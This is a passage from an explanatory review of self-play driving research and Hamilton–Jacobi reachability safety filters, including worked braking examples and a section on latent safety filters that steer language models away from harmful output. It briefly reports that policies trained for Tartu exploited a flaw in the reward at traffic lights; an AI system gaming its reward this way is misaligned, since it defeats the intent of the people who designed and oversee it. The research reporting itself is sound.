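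*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to driving on a very large scale. Twelve researchers at Apple carried out the project. Vinitsky was one of seven equal first authors, and Bayen was not an author. The project's simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on eight graphics processors. A single network controls all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, each of which tries to reach its own destinations.

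The road users behave differently because each has its own size, handling and reward. The reward covers reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. The researchers varied the weights on these goals at random, so some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. Each driver has access only to its own weights, so the policy has to learn to handle its neighbours without seeing theirs.

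A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. At the paper's figure of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run would cost under $8,000. The researchers then tested one policy on three public benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without further training. It beat the previous best system on each, although each of those systems had been designed or trained for its benchmark.

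On Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The researchers examined them all and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. They blamed most of the others on the benchmark, where some scenarios begin with vehicles and pedestrians already touching. In both nuPlan and Waymax, versions of the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other vehicles, although the abstract describes driving "amidst human drivers". In Waymax these vehicles followed the recorded paths of real drivers. The results are good evidence that the policy can handle unfamiliar roads and traffic it never trained with, but weaker evidence that it can handle human drivers.

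The paper's most striking figure, an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, comes from a separate simulation. For this test, the researchers reduced the random disturbances, let the policy act more often and set every road user to put safety first. The same policy controlled every road user, so the figure measures how safely it drives among cautious copies of itself, not its safety on real roads. For reference, the researchers note that American drivers average one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, compared with over 3 million kilometres between incidents in the simulation. But those drivers share the road with tired and distracted people and have to observe the traffic themselves, while the simulator gave the policy the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles.

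### Teaching self-trained drivers human habits

A policy trained by self-play can learn conventions that work only with copies of itself, and more practice does not fix this. Traffic flows equally well in a simulation where every car drives on the left and in one where every car drives on the right, but a driver from one would be dangerous in the other. Copies of a policy can also settle on less obvious conventions, such as how small a gap to accept when merging.

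In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), Cornelisse and Vinitsky addressed this with human-regularised PPO. The method first trains a policy to imitate recorded human driving, then penalises the self-play policy for straying too far from it. The resulting drivers were more human-like and coordinated better with recorded traffic, but the experiment was small. The simulator ran at only 2,000 steps a second, and training on 200 traffic scenes took five days. Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, including Cornelisse and Vinitsky, then built *GPUDrive* (2024), a simulator that runs over a million steps a second. Policies trained in it learned within minutes to reach their destinations in recorded Waymo traffic scenes.

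A faster simulator made it possible to ask how much human data the method needs. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, again including Vinitsky, used a very simple reward: plus one for reaching the destination, minus one for a collision or leaving the road. Gigaflow's team had called their own reward "minimalistic", but Cornelisse and colleagues count nine terms in it that needed individual tuning. Gigaflow used no human driving data, but its designers had put some of their own knowledge of good driving into the reward. The 2026 experiment replaced that knowledge with recordings:

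training loss = PPO loss + λ × (difference from the imitation policy)

Training lowers this loss, and *λ* sets how strongly the imitation policy influences the self-play policy. The difference measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are in the situations that the self-play policy meets. The researchers trained each policy on about 63 years of simulated driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They tested it on 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

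The policy caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of the scenes without human data and in 0.7 per cent with 30 minutes of it. More human data brought little further improvement. A leading imitation system trained on 52 days of data had a collision rate of 1.6 per cent. The remaining collisions were also milder. In a comparison of two of the policies, the share with an impact above 15 miles an hour fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. The regularised drivers kept larger gaps, gave way more often and took an average of 64 time steps to finish a scene instead of 38.

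With the human data, the policy left the road in 1.4 per cent of scenes, compared with 0.6 per cent without the data, so its overall success rate hardly changed despite other improvements. It still caused collisions in 2 to 3 per cent of the 200 most difficult scenes. The recorded drivers cannot react to the policy, so the test shows whether it fits in with what people did on that occasion, but not how they would have responded to it.

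Vinitsky's interest in human conventions goes back to the student paper on social norms. Bayen did not co-author that paper or the self-play driving papers. The main things Vinitsky kept from Berkeley were PPO, multi-agent learning and the practice of building simulators for others to use. He dropped the reward for smoother traffic and no longer uses formulas to simulate human drivers in training.

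Other researchers have extended this work. *SPACeR* (2025), by Chang and colleagues, replaces the small imitation policy with a large model of human driving. *SHRED* (2026) describes Gigaflow as its closest precedent among methods that use no demonstrations, but gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different physics and rewards. Cornelisse also co-authored *Learning to drive in new cities without human demonstrations* (2026), which addresses the related problem of adapting to an unfamiliar place.

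The clearest case of reuse is the work of a team that hopes to put a self-play driver on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. For *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), the team trained policies on a map of the city with PufferDrive, a newer simulator from Vinitsky's lab, and borrowed ideas from Gigaflow. The policies nearly always turned from the correct lane and got through the team's test intersections without collisions, but they fell short of Gigaflow's results on CARLA and Waymax. The policies also ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

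## Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and the safety filters built on it

The self-play policies for Tartu depended on cooperative traffic, but Hamilton–Jacobi reachability assumes that anything outside the controller's command will do the most harm it can. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) shows how to compute every state from which such an opponent could force a failure.

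### Safety as a game

In this game, a controller steers away from a set of failure states, while an opponent chooses the disturbance to steer towards them. For two aircraft at high altitude, failure means coming within five nautical miles of each other. The backward reachable set contains every state from which the opponent can force a failure within a given time, whatever the controller does.

The second player, the disturbance, may respond to the controller's current action but not to its future ones. Real wind does not respond to the controller's actions, but this rule gives any advantage to the disturbance, so the resulting set cannot be smaller than the true one for a controller that reacts to the current state.

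To compute the set, Mitchell and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a number. They chose a function *g(x)* that measures how far a state *x* is from failure. It is positive outside the failure set, zero on its edge and negative inside. Time *t* runs up to zero, so *t* = −5 means that five seconds remain. The value *v(x, t)* is the smallest margin that occurs in the remaining time if both players play as well as possible. It satisfies this equation:

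∂v/∂t + min{ 0, H(x, ∇v) } = 0, with v(x, 0) = g(x)

H(x, p) = max over a of min over b of p · f(x, a, b)

Here *f* is the rate at which the state changes under the control *a* and the disturbance *b*. The gradient ∇v, which replaces *p* in the second line, measures how much the value rises with each part of the state. Their product is the rate at which the margin changes as the system moves. The controller picks *a* to maximize this rate and the disturbance picks *b* to minimize it, which gives the Hamiltonian, *H*. The term ∂v/∂t is the change in value with time at a fixed state. With no time left, the value is the present margin *g*, and the computation works backwards from there. As the horizon lengthens, the value falls wherever *H* is negative and stays the same elsewhere.

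Without the "min{0, …}", the equation would measure the margin only at the final moment, and an aircraft that passed through a collision before then would count as safe. Mitchell and colleagues therefore let the second player slow or freeze the system by multiplying *f* by a number between 0 and 1. The player's best choice is 1 when *H* is negative and 0 when it is positive, which gives min{0, H}. The slowed or frozen system visits only states that the original would have visited, so the change preserves failures and adds no new ones.

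If the value *v* at a state is zero or less, the second player can bring the margin down to zero. If it is positive, the controller can avoid failure for the whole period. The backward reachable set is therefore the set of states where *v* ≤ 0, called the "zero sublevel set" of *v*.

Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, reports that André Platzer found a circular step in the published proof of this, in one half of a lemma. The version in Mitchell's 2002 thesis makes a slightly weaker claim and avoids the problem. The change concerns a strict inequality, so it probably matters only for states exactly on the boundary.

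### A car that has to stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can slow it at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If a disturbance, such as a downhill slope, can reduce that deceleration by up to 1 metre per second squared, the car may need up to 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres.

The state is the distance *d* to the obstacle and the speed *s*, and the margin *g* equals *d*. The table gives the solution at 20 metres a second, with distances beyond the obstacle shown as negative.

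| Horizon (seconds) | Unsafe if closer than (metres) | Value at 60 metres | Value at 45 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 45 |
| 1 | 18 | 42 | 27 |
| 2 | 32 | 28 | 13 |
| 3 | 42 | 18 | 3 |
| 4 | 48 | 12 | −3 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | −5 |

After five seconds the car has stopped and the unsafe distance no longer grows. The value at any speed *s* is then *v* = *d* − *s*² ÷ 8. At 20 metres a second, an extra metre of distance raises it by 1, and an extra metre a second of speed lowers it by 5. The shrinking distance therefore contributes −20 to *H*, full braking +25 and the disturbance −5. These sum to zero, as the equation requires when the value has stopped changing.

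This gives a safety filter. While *d* is greater than *s*² ÷ 8, any controller may drive the car, even an untrained neural network. When *d* falls to *s*² ÷ 8, the filter applies the brakes fully. At 20 metres a second, the car may still accelerate with 60 metres of road left, but must brake at 50. A real filter has to act slightly earlier because the car keeps moving between checks. At this speed, with ten checks a second, it travels 2 metres between them.

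### Two aircraft, and the limits of a grid

Most problems have no such simple formula, so a computer has to solve the equation numerically. Mitchell and colleagues tested their program on a pursuit game that A. W. Merz had solved on paper in 1972. Two identical vehicles move at constant speed and control only their turning. The pursuer tries to cause a collision, and the evader tries to avoid one. Three numbers describe the state, two for the pursuer's position relative to the evader and one for its relative heading.

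*Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets* (Mitchell, 2004) gives both vehicles a speed of 5 and a maximum turn rate of 1 radian per unit of time, and defines a collision as coming within 5 units. The unsafe set stopped growing after about 2.6 units of time. Mitchell and colleagues compared its surface with about 240,000 exact points. The average error was under 3 per cent of a grid cell, and the largest was about one cell. However, the error can go either way, so the program may label a thin layer of unsafe states as safe. A filter that relies on the computed set therefore needs an extra margin.

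They also applied the method to about 1,600 cases from the air traffic control centre in Oakland, California, treating each aircraft in turn as the pursuer. In one case, a flight from Anchorage to Los Angeles entered the unsafe set of a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco, and the controller told the San Francisco flight to descend. The method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms, which is encouraging because a worst-case method could easily have raised hundreds. The paper does not give the number of real conflicts, so it is harder to judge how well the test checked for missed ones.

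The main obstacle to wider use was the size of the grid. At 100 points per dimension, a three-dimensional grid has a million points and a six-dimensional grid has a trillion. At eight bytes per point, the first takes 8 megabytes to store and the second takes 8 terabytes. In 2005, problems with up to three dimensions ran quickly enough for interactive use, and those with four or five were slow but feasible. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial from Tomlin's group, describes ways to split some larger systems, including a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), into small ones. These methods work only if the system has a suitable structure.

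### A drone that learns without crashing

In the braking example, a wrong model can cause a crash. If the slope can reduce the car's deceleration by 2 metres per second squared instead of 1, the car needs 67 metres to stop, but the filter brakes only at 50. Assuming 2 from the start is safe, but makes the car brake 17 metres too early whenever 1 would have been enough. The 2005 method is also too cautious, as its authors acknowledge, because it treats an unknown constant, such as a vehicle's mass, as if it could change from moment to moment in the most harmful way.

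*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) addressed both problems by updating the disturbance limit from data. The team, which included Jeremy Gillula and Tomlin, worked with quadrotors learning to fly up and down. Their model had two dimensions, altitude and vertical speed, and an unknown force that could vary with both. A Gaussian process estimated this force and its uncertainty, and the 95 per cent confidence interval became the new disturbance limit. The filter let the learned controller act only if the safety value was positive and recent measurements left enough confidence in the estimated limit.

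The first experiment used a fixed limit of 1.5 metres per second squared. The drone had to alternate between heights of 1.5 metres and 0.1 metres. The learning algorithm started with all its weights at zero, so the drone's first action was to fall, and the filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The filter then intervened constantly for a while, which slowed the learning because the algorithm learned little from actions it had not chosen. After about 40 seconds the learned controller managed to climb, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the target heights. The drone did not crash at any point in the experiment.

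In the second experiment, the filter computed a new limit after 10 seconds of flight, but it was too optimistic. When the drone measured forces close to that limit, the filter's confidence in the limit fell, and it kept the drone away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the filter computed a better limit, and the resulting safe set was still larger than the original.

In the third experiment, Fisac and colleagues introduced a force that the model did not include by switching on a fan near the floor at about 45 seconds. The drone hit the ground repeatedly without the confidence check, but when the check was running, it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the affected area.

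This is a good but partial answer to the objection that the model may be wrong. The faster confidence check the team used in flight guarantees safety only locally, and the drone must encounter the first signs of a mismatch with the model while it still has room to retreat. A motion-capture system also supplied the drone's exact position, which a drone outdoors would have to estimate.

### Learning the safety value

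Reinforcement learning can avoid the grid by estimating values from the states that a system visits. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, whereas a safety value depends on the worst moment. Leaving out the disturbance for simplicity, it satisfies:

v(x) = min{ g(x), max over actions of v(next state) }

This equation has false solutions. If no margin in the problem is below −100, then *v* = −100 everywhere satisfies it, and a learning algorithm could settle there. In 2019 Fisac and others introduced a discount factor *γ*, slightly below 1, which *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets as the probability that an episode continues:

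v(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over actions of v(next state) }

This version has only one solution, and standard algorithms can learn it. But it gives some weight to the present margin, which can make a state look safe when failure is unavoidable. In the braking example, a car 45 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres a second cannot stop in time. With ten steps a second, its discounted value is still about +2.6 metres when *γ* = 0.99, but is correctly negative, at about −4 metres, when *γ* = 0.999.

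Two recent papers propose ways to remove this error. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) develops a discounted equation that keeps the original boundary between safe and unsafe states. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives credit only when the system safely reaches a known base set. With this rule, discounting lowers a fixed policy's values but does not change which states it succeeds from.

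*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) solves the Hamilton–Jacobi equation with a neural network instead of a grid. Training requires no precomputed solutions. It penalises the network wherever its slopes violate the equation or its value at the final time differs from *g*. Because the slopes matter as much as the values, the network is built from sine functions, which reproduce slopes well.

On the two-vehicle game, training took 16 hours on one graphics processor, and the unsafe set had a volume error of 0.43 per cent. A nine-dimensional game with two evaders and one pursuer took 20 hours. A grid for that game with 100 points per dimension would have needed a billion billion points. The larger game also showed that, from some positions, the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide with each other, although each could have escaped alone. Checking the vehicles in pairs had missed this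 danger.

An error of 0.43 per cent is good for an approximation, but it rules out a proof of safety, because the filter may let a controller act freely in a state that is actually unsafe. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge this and suggest using the network's answer as the starting point for a conventional method that can restore the guarantee. This works where the conventional method can still run, but that method struggles most on the largest problems. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise finds that the learning process limits the guarantees, and that good estimates need many samples.

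### Other filters, cameras and language models

Safety filters also have a source outside this line of work, control barrier functions. A control barrier function *h* is positive in safe states, and the filter changes the controller's action as little as possible while preventing *h* from falling too fast. An early paper, from 2014, applied the idea to adaptive cruise control.

In the braking example, *h* could be *d* − *s*² ÷ 8, and the rule could be that *h* may fall each second by no more than its current value. With 60 metres left and a speed of 20 metres a second, *h* is 10, and the car must brake by at least 2 metres per second squared. The reachability filter would not yet intervene. The barrier filter acts earlier and more gently, but a suitable *h* is difficult to find when the brakes have limited force. Reachability can compute one, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*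 (2026) treats the two approaches together.

Another family of filters checks that a backup manoeuvre will still be available before allowing an action. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three of these, and Hsu, Hu and Fisac's survey *The Safety Filter* gives a unified account of the field. The term "safety filter" therefore covers more than reachability, and its popularity alone is not evidence of the 2005 paper's influence.

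All these examples assume that an engineer can write down the state and the failure. A robot with a camera has only images, and a failure such as spilling something is hard to express as a distance. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy extended reachability to such cases in 2025. *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains how these filters work. A world model compresses the images into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how it will change. A classifier trained on labelled failures supplies the margin *g*, and reinforcement learning computes the safety value inside the world model. The wrong-model problem is harder here, because a filter can assign high confidence to a future the world model predicted wrongly. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) builds on the same method and on the 2019 discounting, and aims to let people specify the constraints in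 words.

Researchers have also proposed such filters for generative AI. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of an assistant helping someone to heat food. If the person might put an unsuitable bowl in the microwave, the filter would change the assistant's advice to specify a microwave-safe one. Karnik and Bansal built a working version for language models in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025). They treat text generation as a system whose latent state changes with each token (a word or part of a word). A learned safety value predicts harmful text several tokens ahead, and a filter slightly changes the latent state to steer away from it. They report substantially fewer unsafe outputs, with the text still varied and coherent.

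This does extend the method, but without the original guarantee, which relies on physical limits such as those on brakes and the slope of a road. Nobody has a comparable limit for what a user may type or for the errors of a learned safety value.

### Bayen's share

Rufus Isaacs analysed pursuit games decades before the 2005 theorem. By 2000, Tomlin, John Lygeros and Shankar Sastry had used a time-dependent Hamilton–Jacobi equation for reachable sets, though in a form that was hard to compute. Mitchell and Tomlin then published a version that computers could solve and tested it with Bayen in 2001, but it gave wrong answers on some problems. The 2005 paper corrected this by adding a disturbance input that can freeze the system. In lecture slides, Mitchell (2004) credits this decisive step to himself, Bayen and Tomlin.

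Mitchell's contribution is the easiest to identify because his thesis contains the sounder proof and he also wrote the public software. Bayen's most distinctive contribution was applying reachability to air traffic. He was first author of the 2003 study behind the Oakland test.

Others have built on the joint result. Margellos and Lygeros reused the freezing argument in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (2009) to compute when a system can reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. Fisac and colleagues computed the drone's safe sets with Mitchell's software. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites the 2005 paper for its safety analysis. But most of the later advances came from Tomlin's group and its alumni. Tomlin co-wrote the drone paper and *DeepReach* without Bayen.

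Bayen continued to work on related mathematics, and in 2011 he published *Viability Theory: New Directions* with Jean-Pierre Aubin and Patrick Saint-Pierre. Viability theory studies the states from which a system can stay within its constraints, so it addresses the same safety question by finding the safe states instead of the unsafe ones. It can handle some systems that the 2005 method cannot, such as some whose dynamics change abruptly, but its numerical methods locate the boundary between safe and unsafe states less precisely on the same grid.

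Much of Bayen's later work with Hamilton–Jacobi equations concerned traffic flow. The unknown in these equations is the cumulative number of vehicles that have passed each point on a road. Its rate of change in time is the flow, and the negative of its rate of change along the road is the density. The equation describes how traffic moves and doesn't include an opponent trying to cause a crash.
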